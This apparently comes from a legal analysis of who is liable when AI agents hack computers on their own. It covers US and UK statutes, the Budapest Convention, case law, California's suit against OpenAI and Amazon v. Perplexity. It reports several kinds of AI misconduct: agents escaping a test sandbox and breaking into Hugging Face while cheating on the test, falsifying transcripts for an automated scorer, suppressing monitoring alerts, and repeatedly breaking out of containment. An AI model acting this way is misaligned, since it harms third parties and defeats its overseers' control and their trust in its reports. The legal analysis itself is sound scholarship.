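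The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030. The Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from any "protected computer", a term that includes computers used in interstate or foreign commerce, even if they are outside the United States. The operator wanted the agent to enter computers without authorisation, and it did. The prosecutor does not have to show that the operator had this computer, or any hospital, in mind.

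The Act has separate offences for damage, which means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Reading patient files would not obviously count, but crashing the appointments system would. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer*, requires intentional access without authorisation, followed by reckless impairment. Recklessness is therefore enough for the damage, but the access must be intentional.

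The hospital matters mainly for sentencing. Actual or potential impairment of someone's medical care is one of several harms that raise the maximum prison term for reckless damage from one year to five. The wording does not specify a state of mind for that harm, so an operator who never thought about patients could face the higher maximum, although a defence lawyer might argue that courts should read a mental requirement into it.

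The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* expressly covers unnamed victims. Section 1 applies to someone who causes a computer to perform any function, intending to get access that they know is unauthorised. Under section 1(2), that intent "need not be directed at" any particular program or data, or at data in any particular computer. Because the offence does not require the attempt to succeed, the operator probably commits it by setting the agent to work, before the agent has found the hospital.

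The Act requires a link with the UK, such as the presence of the operator or a target computer there. An agent's choice of victim could therefore give British courts jurisdiction over an operator abroad who had never thought about Britain.

| Offence | State of mind about the intrusion | State of mind about the harm | Maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, obtaining information | Intentional unauthorised access | None | 1 year, or 5 in some cases, such as hacking for financial gain |
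| US, causing damage and loss | Intentional unauthorised access | None | 1 year |
| US, reckless damage | Intentional unauthorised access | Recklessness | 5 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 |
| US, intentional damage | Knowingly sending a program, code or command | Intention | 10 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1; up to life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes death |
| UK, section 1 | Intent to get access, knowing it is unauthorised | None | 2 years |
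| UK, section 3 | Knowing that the act is unauthorised | Intention or recklessness about impairing a computer or data | 10 years |
| UK, section 3ZA | Knowing that the act is unauthorised | Intention or recklessness about serious damage, which can include disrupted health services | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |

The Budapest Convention of 2001, the main treaty on computer crime, sets a minimum for the countries that join it. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) gives the text, which requires them to criminalise intentional access to "the whole or any part of a computer system without right". Again, the victim can be anyone. But countries may add conditions, such as a dishonest aim, and they need not punish attempts at illegal access. So a member could decline to punish a session like the one in the Zhuhai case, in which the agent failed to get into any system.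 US law covers attempts, and the UK offence does not require successful access.

Every offence in the Convention requires intention. But according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), the drafters left the exact meaning of "intentionally" to each country. If the agent crashes the hospital's systems, a country that recognises *dolus eventualis* can treat damage that the operator merely accepted as intentional, while another country may require more than acceptance.

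### A worm that spread further than its author expected

As early as 1991, a US court dealt with an attacker who had not picked his victims. Three years before, a Cornell graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris had released a worm to demonstrate weaknesses in computer security. It could break into machines in four ways, including by guessing passwords. Morris wanted it to spread without slowing anyone down, so it checked whether a computer already had a copy. But he worried that administrators would program their machines to answer "yes" falsely, so he made the worm copy itself after every seventh "yes". He had badly underestimated how often the worm would check. Computers failed around the country, including at universities, military sites and medical research facilities.

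The statute then in force punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that the government also had to prove he intended the loss. The appeals court held in *United States v. Morris*, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, that "intentionally" applied only to the access. One reason was that an earlier version of the law had repeated the mental requirement before the words about damage, and Congress had removed the repetition in 1986. Morris was sentenced to probation, community service and a fine.

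The Morris case would support a prosecution of the hospital's attacker. The court treated the worm's entries as access by Morris, although he had not selected the machines, and it did not accept his miscalculation as a defence. Congress has since rewritten the damage offences, but a person can still commit the least serious of them without intending the damage or being reckless or negligent about it.

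The same opinion helps a defendant whose agent broke into a computer without being asked to. Morris wrote the worm to enter computers where he had no account, so there was little doubt that he intended to gain access. An operator who had asked an agent for a market survey could cite the Senate report the judges relied on, which said that Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access.

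### Wilful blindness, transferred intent and innocent agency

An operator might arrange not to find out whom the agent attacks. Courts have long treated wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge, and the leading definition comes from a civil patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents without mentioning that it was a copy. The Court held that a person is wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so awareness of a mere risk is not enough.

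The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the willful blindness standard could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. The Model Penal Code is less demanding. It treats a person as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe it is untrue. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court case, objected that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy. He also suggested that blame might depend on a person's reasons for staying ignorant.

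An operator who strongly suspects that an agent is inside hospital systems, and turns off its reports to avoid seeing the names, could meet both conditions. BOSSAI's operator, who told his agents not to bother him, probably would not meet them on that fact alone, because people also delegate to save time. A company that puts the chance of a break-out at 5 percent does not believe there is a high probability of one.

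A more basic limit is that wilful blindness can establish only knowledge, while the US access offence requires intention. Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986 to protect people who access someone else's files by accident. Wilful blindness may help to show that an operator knew the owner had not given permission, but it can't show that an operator who wanted sales figures also wanted to break in.

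Under the doctrine of transferred intent, a person who aims at one victim and hits another is as guilty as if they had hit the first. In *R v Latimer* (1886), a man swung his belt at someone in a pub and injured a woman standing nearby, and the English court upheld his conviction. Prosecutors could use the doctrine if an operator named a bank and the agent entered a hospital, but they would rarely need it, because the wording of the computer-crime statutes already covers any computer. The doctrine also applies only when the intended and actual harms are of the same kind. In *R v Pembliton* (1874), a man threw a stone at people and broke a window, and the court quashed his conviction for damaging property. Likewise, intent to steal data would not transfer to a patient's injury.

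Innocent agency covers people who commit a crime through someone who is not to blame. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse poison and said it was medicine for her baby. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and a small child later gave it to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder even though the poison reached the baby by a route she had not planned. An operator could similarly be guilty when an AI agent chooses its own route into a server.

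Strictly, the doctrine concerns people, and software isn't a person. The UK Parliament avoided this problem in sections 3 and 3ZA by defining "doing an act" to include "causing an act to be done". US federal law similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. These rules treat the agent's act as the operator's, but the operator must still have the guilty state of mind.

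### A security test and an office errand

Suppose instead that the operator is a licensed security tester. The client has agreed to an attack on its own network, but the agent follows a connection into a hospital's network. Under the Convention, testing is lawful if the owner has authorised it, but the client cannot authorise access to the hospital's network. The access is therefore unauthorised, and the tester's defence is that they did not intend it.

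That defence is strong. Section 1 of the UK Act requires the person to know that the access they intend is unauthorised, and the tester intended only to access the client's systems. The Senate report quoted in *Morris* supports a similar reading of the US Act, because it focuses on people with a clear intent to enter files without authorisation. Transferred intent does not help the prosecutor either, since the tester had no guilty intent to transfer.

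The position changes if the tester sees the hospital's name in the log at noon and tells the agent to continue, because that instruction is a new act done with knowledge. If the tester merely leaves the agent running, the prosecutor has to rely on a failure to act, which is a crime only if the person had a legal duty to act. The English case *R v Miller* (1983) is a useful precedent. A man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. He was guilty of arson because he had created the danger and did nothing about it. A court might apply the same reasoning to a runaway agent, although no US or UK computer misuse statute expressly creates a duty to act.

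Suppose a sales manager tells an agent to find out what competitors charge, and the agent guesses the password to a wholesaler's private price list. The manager had a lawful purpose and did not know about the break-in. Even if they should have foreseen it, neither the US nor the UK Act makes negligent access an offence.

Neither the US Act nor the UK Act contains an offence of reckless access. Under the US Act, recklessness matters only for damage that follows an intentional intrusion. The UK offences that include recklessness still require the person to know that the act is unauthorised. A manager who is aware of a serious risk that the agent will break in, and runs the agent anyway, may therefore commit none of these offences. In Germany, the same manager could be guilty of illegal access if the court found that they had been willing to accept a break-in to get the information.

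If the manager then reads the log and gives the agent the same instructions again, a jury could reasonably infer that the manager now wants the agent to break in.

### Testing three scenarios

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from a US law firm, divides cases under the CFAA into three scenarios:

- the user intentionally directs the agent to hack
- the user gives broad or vague instructions, and the agent breaks in
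- the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated or authorised

The firm treats an attack the user directed as an ordinary hacking case in which the agent is the user's tool. When the user's instructions were vague, it thinks the central question is whether the break-in was a foreseeable enough result of them. It considers an unanticipated attack the hardest to prosecute.

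The classification works well at its two extremes, but the "broad or vague" category combines different kinds of instruction. The operator in the hospital case was vague about the victim but explicit about the method. That instruction belongs with directed hacking, since the statute concerns the method. "Make me money" is vague about both victim and method, and only this kind of vagueness raises a real doubt about intention.

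Foreseeability is also an awkward test for an offence of intention, because a result can be foreseeable to a reasonable person without having occurred to the defendant, as in negligence. Alston & Bird partly recognise this when they ask whether the deployment amounted to "knowing participation" in the intrusion, but the access offence requires more than knowledge. Foreseeability is better used as evidence of intention. If a user gave an agent attack tools and told it to make money, a jury might not believe that the user was surprised, though in experiments people blamed a user much less when the AI had chosen to hack.

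The Hugging Face intrusion prompted the advisory, which the firm published on 30 July 2026, about four weeks before OpenAI and METR released their reports. The firm's analysis of unanticipated attacks assumes no similar earlier incidents, and the firm accepts that ignored warnings could change its conclusion. OpenAI's report then disclosed the earlier security alerts about its agents. These alerts are at most evidence of recklessness, whereas a charge of illegal access would require proof that someone intended the agents to enter a computer without authorisation.

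According to Alston & Bird, no case had yet addressed criminal liability under the CFAA for autonomous hacking by AI agents. Civil courts had begun to apply the Act to agents, as in Amazon's suit against Perplexity over a shopping assistant.

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells the US Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and the laws on identity fraud and wire fraud against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". This specifically includes people who employ agents to obtain data unlawfully, if someone then uses the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

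Alston & Bird describe the order as covering "autonomous-agent activity", which is broader than its wording. The order's terms "utilizes" and "employing" describe a person using AI to commit a crime, and its section on prosecutions does not mention agents that broke in without anyone asking. The order creates no offence and cannot lower the level of fault Congress has set. Prosecutors following it would naturally begin with operators who ordered a break-in, and those cases would settle little about the harder ones in which nobody did.

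### Companies and the people who supply agents

A company can commit an offence under the CFAA, but courts have to look to its people for the required state of mind. US federal courts hold a company responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court also allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. That could matter at OpenAI, where some staff had seen the agents' earlier message board but leaders had not understood its significance.

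Other courts have been more cautious. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove a contractor's guilty knowledge in a civil fraud case by combining what individual employees innocently knew. Combining knowledge also does not establish intent, because two employees who each know half of a risk do not together intend a break-in. English courts have traditionally looked for one person senior enough to count as the company's directing mind, which leaves even less room for combining what several employees knew.

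The Budapest Convention requires countries to make it possible to hold a company liable if a senior person's lack of supervision or control allowed someone under the company's authority to commit an offence for its benefit. But the offender must be a "natural person", meaning a human, so the rule doesn't apply if only the agent broke in, even if supervision was poor.

In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that a company that has substantial control over an algorithm and benefits substantially from it should answer for the harm the algorithm causes as if an employee had caused it. This would stop companies from reducing their liability by replacing staff with software.

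The comparison is hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack. An agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server, but this would count as guilty knowledge only if a court decided that written reasoning is a state of mind. Prosecutors would also have to show that the agents acted at least partly for OpenAI's benefit, even though the agents were trying to cheat on the company's test.

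Under section 3A of the UK Act, a supplier commits an offence by supplying a program while believing that it is likely to be used for a computer crime, even without knowing who will use it or against whom. The equivalent article of the Convention is narrower. It covers programs designed or adapted primarily for such offences, requires an intention that someone use them for that purpose, and protects authorised testing. The publisher of a hacking agent that both testers and criminals use could have a good defence under the Convention's wording and a weaker one under the UK Act, depending on what the publisher believed about its users.

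### War crimes

During an armed conflict, the operator may be a soldier, and the definition of the crime can include the kind of victim. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), it is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against a hospital that is not a military objective. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless the treaty provides otherwise. A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2009, ICC judges in the case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba held that this definition excludes both recklessness and *dolus eventualis*.

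Suppose a commander orders an agent to disable the enemy's supply systems, and it shuts down a hospital. The prosecutor has to show that the commander directed the attack at a hospital, although an ordinary hacking case wouldn't require a named victim. Awareness of a risk isn't enough, but if the commander released the agent against every server in a large city, the prosecutor could argue that hitting hospitals was practically certain. The shutdown would also have to qualify as an "attack", which merely copying files probably would not.

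The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that recklessness was enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians. A court using that broader standard might convict a commander whom the ICC would acquit.

Command responsibility uses a lower standard of fault, since a military commander can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes they should have known about. But Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies only to crimes the commander's forces commit. If no soldier intended the attack and an agent can't commit a crime, there is no underlying crime for which the commander can be held responsible.

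Autonomy alone need not put intent in doubt. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) gives the example of Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 in the control systems of an Iranian uranium plant. Stuxnet needed human help to get inside, but could then manipulate data without live instructions from its creators.

### Proposals to punish the agent or the deployment

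Gabriel Hallevy proposed three models in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). Under "perpetration-via-another", the AI is an innocent agent and the programmer or user is the offender. Under "natural-probable-consequence", a programmer or user is liable if they should have foreseen the AI's offence. Under "direct liability", the AI itself is guilty if it performs the forbidden act and has an internal state that meets the law's definition of fault.

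Perpetration through an AI fits the hospital case and adds little to existing law. The natural-probable-consequence model would matter more, because if the operator ordered a break-in and a patient came to foreseeable harm, it could make the operator guilty of the further offence. This would often punish people for more than they intended, an objection that led the UK Supreme Court in *R v Jogee* (2016) to hold that foreseeing a companion's crime is only evidence of intending it. The sales manager planned no crime, so the model would apply only if there were an offence of negligence, and neither statute contains one for unauthorised access.

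Direct liability would let a court condemn the attack even if nobody intended it, but the court would have to decide what to punish. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, many running on the same model. Shutting down one agent would not affect the others, and deleting the model would mainly harm its owner.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar position through Promise Theory, which treats each part of a system as responsible only for what it controls. On this view, a language model can suggest an action, but the program that receives the suggestion decides whether to carry it out and is responsible for doing so. Burgess argues that the law could hold AI agents responsible where tracing responsibility to people is impractical, though he also says that an agent's owner is ultimately responsible and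 that negligent operating policies could shift the blame.

This is useful for finding where a bad decision entered a system, but as a rule for criminal courts, it would reward operators who make themselves hard to trace. It also concerns who could have stopped an action, and a person may fail to stop something without intending it to happen.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch conclude that the drawbacks of punishing AI, including the need to give it some legal personality, are probably too great while better options exist. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, such as new negligence offences, along with wider civil liability. They still argue that convicting an AI could express condemnation on behalf of victims and might encourage developers to be careful, and that the law could construct a mental state for AI much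 as it does for companies.

In July 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, published *AI and the Law*, a discussion paper that makes no recommendations. It warns that an autonomous system may cause harm for which no person is liable, partly because many crimes require knowledge or intention. It raises legal personality for AI as a possible future response. An agent with legal personality could be prosecuted, but it is hard to see what a fine would achieve unless the agent had its own assets.

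An offence of reckless deployment would address the gap in the US and UK statutes more directly. It would apply to anyone who runs an agent while aware of a substantial and unjustified risk that it will break into other people's systems. The sales manager who saw the risk and ignored it could be guilty, and the prosecutor would not have to prove an intention to break in or address the agent's state of mind.

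The main objection to the offence is that almost every capable agent carries some risk of this kind, so it could deter security researchers and ordinary businesses. Even a dangerous test can be justified if it helps developers find a problem before release. A legislature could limit the offence to operators who had seen the same agent break out before and had not taken reasonable steps to contain it. That would make cases easier to prove, because logs of the earlier breakout would be evidence of what the operator knew. But it would also give operators a reason not to read their logs, so the offence would need to cover wilful blindness or come with a duty to monitor.

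## Claims that do not need proof of intent: the litigation so far

When an AI agent breaks into a company that nobody told it to attack, prosecutors may be unable to show that anyone intended the intrusion. A civil court can often decide the case without resolving whether anyone did. Most of the claims that plaintiffs and regulators have brought over AI harms depend mainly on how dangerous the defendant's conduct was, what precautions the defendant took and what it told the public.

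### What a plaintiff has to prove

Negligence is the most familiar claim. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have taken, and thereby caused a loss. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed the required care as a formula. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

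*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of that harm. Suppose better isolation for a hacking test costs $200,000 and would prevent a 5 percent chance of a break-out that does $10 million of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $500,000, so a tester who skips the isolation is negligent. This is true whether one company bears the whole risk or ten thousand companies share it, so the tester need not have foreseen which one the agent would attack.

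| Claim | What the plaintiff must show about the defendant's state of mind | Main obstacle after an agent's intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Nothing, if a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk | Courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses |
| Public nuisance | No intent to harm, but sometimes knowledge of the danger | The danger must affect a considerable number of people |
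| Unfair competition, in California | Nothing | Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property and cannot claim damages |
| Strict product liability | Nothing | There must be a defective product on the market |

In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they had lost because of a gas leak that had not damaged their property. This rule on financial losses could matter to a hacked company, whose main costs may be investigators' fees and staff time.

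Nuisance claims can still require proof of a mental state. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes, but the plaintiffs had to prove that the companies knew it was dangerous.

Plaintiffs often combine these claims. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads strict product liability and negligence over the product's design and a failure to warn. Florida's suit against OpenAI includes negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. On 14 October 2026, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits, which *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares to recently settled claims against Meta. These state suits concern what chatbots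 told their users, not intrusions.

### California v. OpenAI

California brought two of these claims over the Hugging Face intrusion when it sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

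The state alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in an exploitable environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by giving assurances that it ran such tests in secure environments while failing to follow its own policies.

California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. A prosecutor would have to choose between the two, since ignoring the signs may amount to recklessness and missing them is at most negligence, but California can plead both. OpenAI's account of the alerts in May and June supports part of the allegation. Those alerts did not point to Hugging Face, but civil courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable.

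California also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state describes some attacks similar to the one on Hugging Face, including on foreign government databases that held health information, but the total could include much less serious events. The number matters because the Hugging Face attack is over, and a court deciding whether to order changes will want to know whether the danger continues. For the same reason, the state cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents used inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

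California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks the return of money that people and organisations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI. The deception claim could cost far more if the court counts each misleading statement as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated by counting individual misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants. OpenAI may therefore face larger penalties for how it described its safeguards than for the attack itself.

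OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, and said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. The state disputes that last claim, alleging that OpenAI answered subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

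The argument about other labs is a weak defence on its own. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, even though few competitors had them, reasoning that a whole industry can be careless. If every major lab had seen agents misbehave in this way before July, the attack was also easier to foresee. The later safeguards are more useful to OpenAI because they affect whether a court needs to order anything.

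Four days before California sued, four non-profits brought their own unfair competition case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports that agents tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The non-profits argue that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems. Unlike the attorney general, the non-profits will have to show that they themselves lost money or property.

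### What companies have to report

A state must learn of an incident before it can sue over it. California's frontier AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

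The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to this category, and only to tests designed to produce such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion might not cover the false entries in its agents' transcripts. But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and small, obvious falsehoods aimed at an automated scorer are poor evidence of that risk. KQED was therefore probably right to conclude that OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

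The gap made little difference in July, because Hugging Face had noticed the attack and OpenAI announced its role within days. It matters more for incidents that no victim detects. California got the figure of 80-plus from OpenAI after opening an investigation, and it served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's new framework provides for more disclosure, but the company adopted it voluntarily. Even a mandatory report would go to the state, not the public.

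### The defence that the AI acted on its own

Another California law, Assembly Bill 316, has been in force since January 2026. Under this law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue, as a defence, that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The law does not create a new claim, and defendants can still offer other defences and evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. Suppose a wholesaler sues a sales manager whose agent guessed the password to a private price list. The manager can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but can argue that no reasonable user would have expected an agent to guess passwords. Much of the same evidence could support either argument.

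The bill matters more when a defendant argues that the agent was an independent wrongdoer. A person who carelessly creates a danger can sometimes escape liability if a third party then does something unforeseeable and criminal. Without the bill, a developer might compare its agent to that third party. The bill appears to rule out that comparison, although a court will have to decide how far the exception for evidence about causation still allows it.

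The wording refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI might argue that it does not apply to a suit by the state. It also applies only in civil cases and, as Alston & Bird note, does not change federal criminal law.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main US computer crime statute, the CFAA, also allows victims to sue. The plaintiff needs less proof than a prosecutor, but must still show intentional access and losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Hugging Face would have trouble showing that OpenAI intended the access. In Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity, the visits were plainly deliberate, and the parties disputed who had made them and whose permission counted.

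Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The shopper's own computer communicates with Amazon.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise such products. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the agent's visits had continued after several cease-and-desist notices (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

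In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, though stays kept it from taking effect. She found that Perplexity's access to customers' Amazon accounts was probably unauthorised because Amazon had refused permission, even if the customers had agreed. Alston & Bird observed that her reasoning depended much more on Amazon's refusal than on whether a person had directed each access. Under that reasoning, a company that keeps its agent running after a clear refusal gains little by arguing that the agent chose its own steps. The same reasoning would rarely help the victim of an agent that picks its own targets, because the victim usually learns of the agent only after the break-in.

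The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction on 4 August. It held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the shopper accessed Amazon's computers with the tool's help. Since Perplexity had probably not accessed them, Amazon's refusal no longer decided the case. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, because they worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

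On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel, according to Yona. A software trade association supported the request, arguing that the ruling left "profound uncertainty" about when the company behind an agent is responsible for it, as MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling therefore stands, and the case goes back to the district court.

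The ruling is narrow because the judges decided only who was likely to win on the existing record and left open claims in tort or contract. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result could differ for a more autonomous agent, or one whose developer's servers contact the website directly. In McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks how the decision affects users, who might now face claims themselves.

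In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI ran the agents on its own infrastructure and no outside customer had given them a task, so a court could more easily find that OpenAI had accessed the victim's computers. But ZwillGen, a law firm, reads the Ninth Circuit's ruling to mean that an AI agent cannot "intentionally" access a computer. On that reading, the aims in the agents' written reasoning could not substitute for the intention that OpenAI's staff lacked, which makes negligence and similar claims more attractive.

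### Europe's liability for defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further in removing fault from the case. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely.

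Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A defendant can still escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. A developer whose agents had repeatedly broken out of tests would find the defence hard to argue.

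Even so, the directive would not have helped Hugging Face. It allows only individuals to claim, and it does not cover data used for professional purposes. The research model behind most of the attack was also never on the market. The directive would better suit a family whose photographs were destroyed by an agent that a neighbour had bought. The family could sue the manufacturer but probably not the neighbour, because the directive applies to those who make and supply products. They could not claim if the agent had only copied the photographs, because the directive covers only the destruction or corruption of data. It also exempts free software that volunteers publish non-commercially.

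Assembly Bill 316, by contrast, applies to any kind of harm and covers companies as plaintiffs and users as defendants. The plaintiff must still prove carelessness if the underlying claim requires it.

### Risky agents without intentions

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin offer a general argument for claims of this kind in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many laws make liability depend on intention, and Ayres and Balkin hold that current AI systems lack intentions in the human sense. If liability depends on the system's intentions, a company could avoid liability by giving a machine work that a person used to do.

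Ayres and Balkin propose that the law treat an AI system as an agent that acts for people and creates risks, and judge those people by objective standards. A court could presume that those people intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences, require them to take reasonable care, or hold them strictly liable. One of their examples is defamation. US law protects speakers who make honest mistakes about public figures, partly so that fear of a lawsuit does not silence people. Software can't be frightened into silence, so they compare a program that produces a libel to a defective product.

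Claims that do not need proof of intent work well for deciding who pays. A victim's losses are the same whether the attack came from a thief or from a badly run test, and the company that ran the test could have prevented them more easily than the victim could.

But an objective standard alone cannot distinguish a careless operator from a malicious one. Suppose a thief and the sales manager each run the same agent, and it copies the same price list. Both failed to take reasonable care, so both owe the wholesaler the same compensation, although the thief wanted the break-in and the manager would have been appalled by it. Presuming that people intend foreseeable consequences makes this worse, since it would label the manager an intentional wrongdoer.

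Civil law offers a partial answer, because courts can consider a defendant's state of mind after establishing liability. California courts weigh wilfulness when they set unfair competition penalties. They can also award punitive damages against a defendant who consciously disregarded other people's safety, although a company generally pays them only if a senior person was at fault. Such fault could be difficult to show at OpenAI if its leaders did not understand the earlier alerts.

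Compensation also does little to deter an attacker whom the victim cannot identify or who cannot pay. Civil claims are therefore most useful against established companies like OpenAI. They would do much less against the Zhuhai hacker, so criminal law and its questions about intention are still needed in his case.

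## State responsibility: when the agent's choice counts as the state's act

International law looks better suited than criminal law to agents that pick their own victims, because a state can often be responsible even if nobody intended the harm. But the victim's government still has to connect the intrusion to a state and identify a rule that the intrusion broke.

Suppose an operator tells an agent to gather intelligence on energy firms. The agent finds that a power company and a hospital in a neutral country use the same remote-maintenance service, and it enters the hospital's network to look for a way into the power company's. The operator may be a military unit, a private contractor or a group of volunteers whom a state tolerates. The legal result depends on which of these it is, even though the agent does the same thing in each case.

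### Attribution and breach

Under Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) explains that an intention to harm is not a general requirement. Unless the rule in question requires a particular state of mind, "it is only the act of a State that matters".

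The Commission separates primary rules, which impose obligations, from secondary rules, which determine who answers for a breach. The ban on using force, for example, is a primary rule. The Articles contain only secondary rules, so intent matters only if a primary rule requires it.

International lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state must be at fault to be responsible. Haataja (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and Attribution in the Law of State Responsibility*, describes a theory under which a state is responsible only if its officials were culpable or at least negligent. The Articles largely reject that theory, so the hospital's government can first ask whose conduct the intrusion was and leave the motive until later.

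### From a person's conduct to a state's

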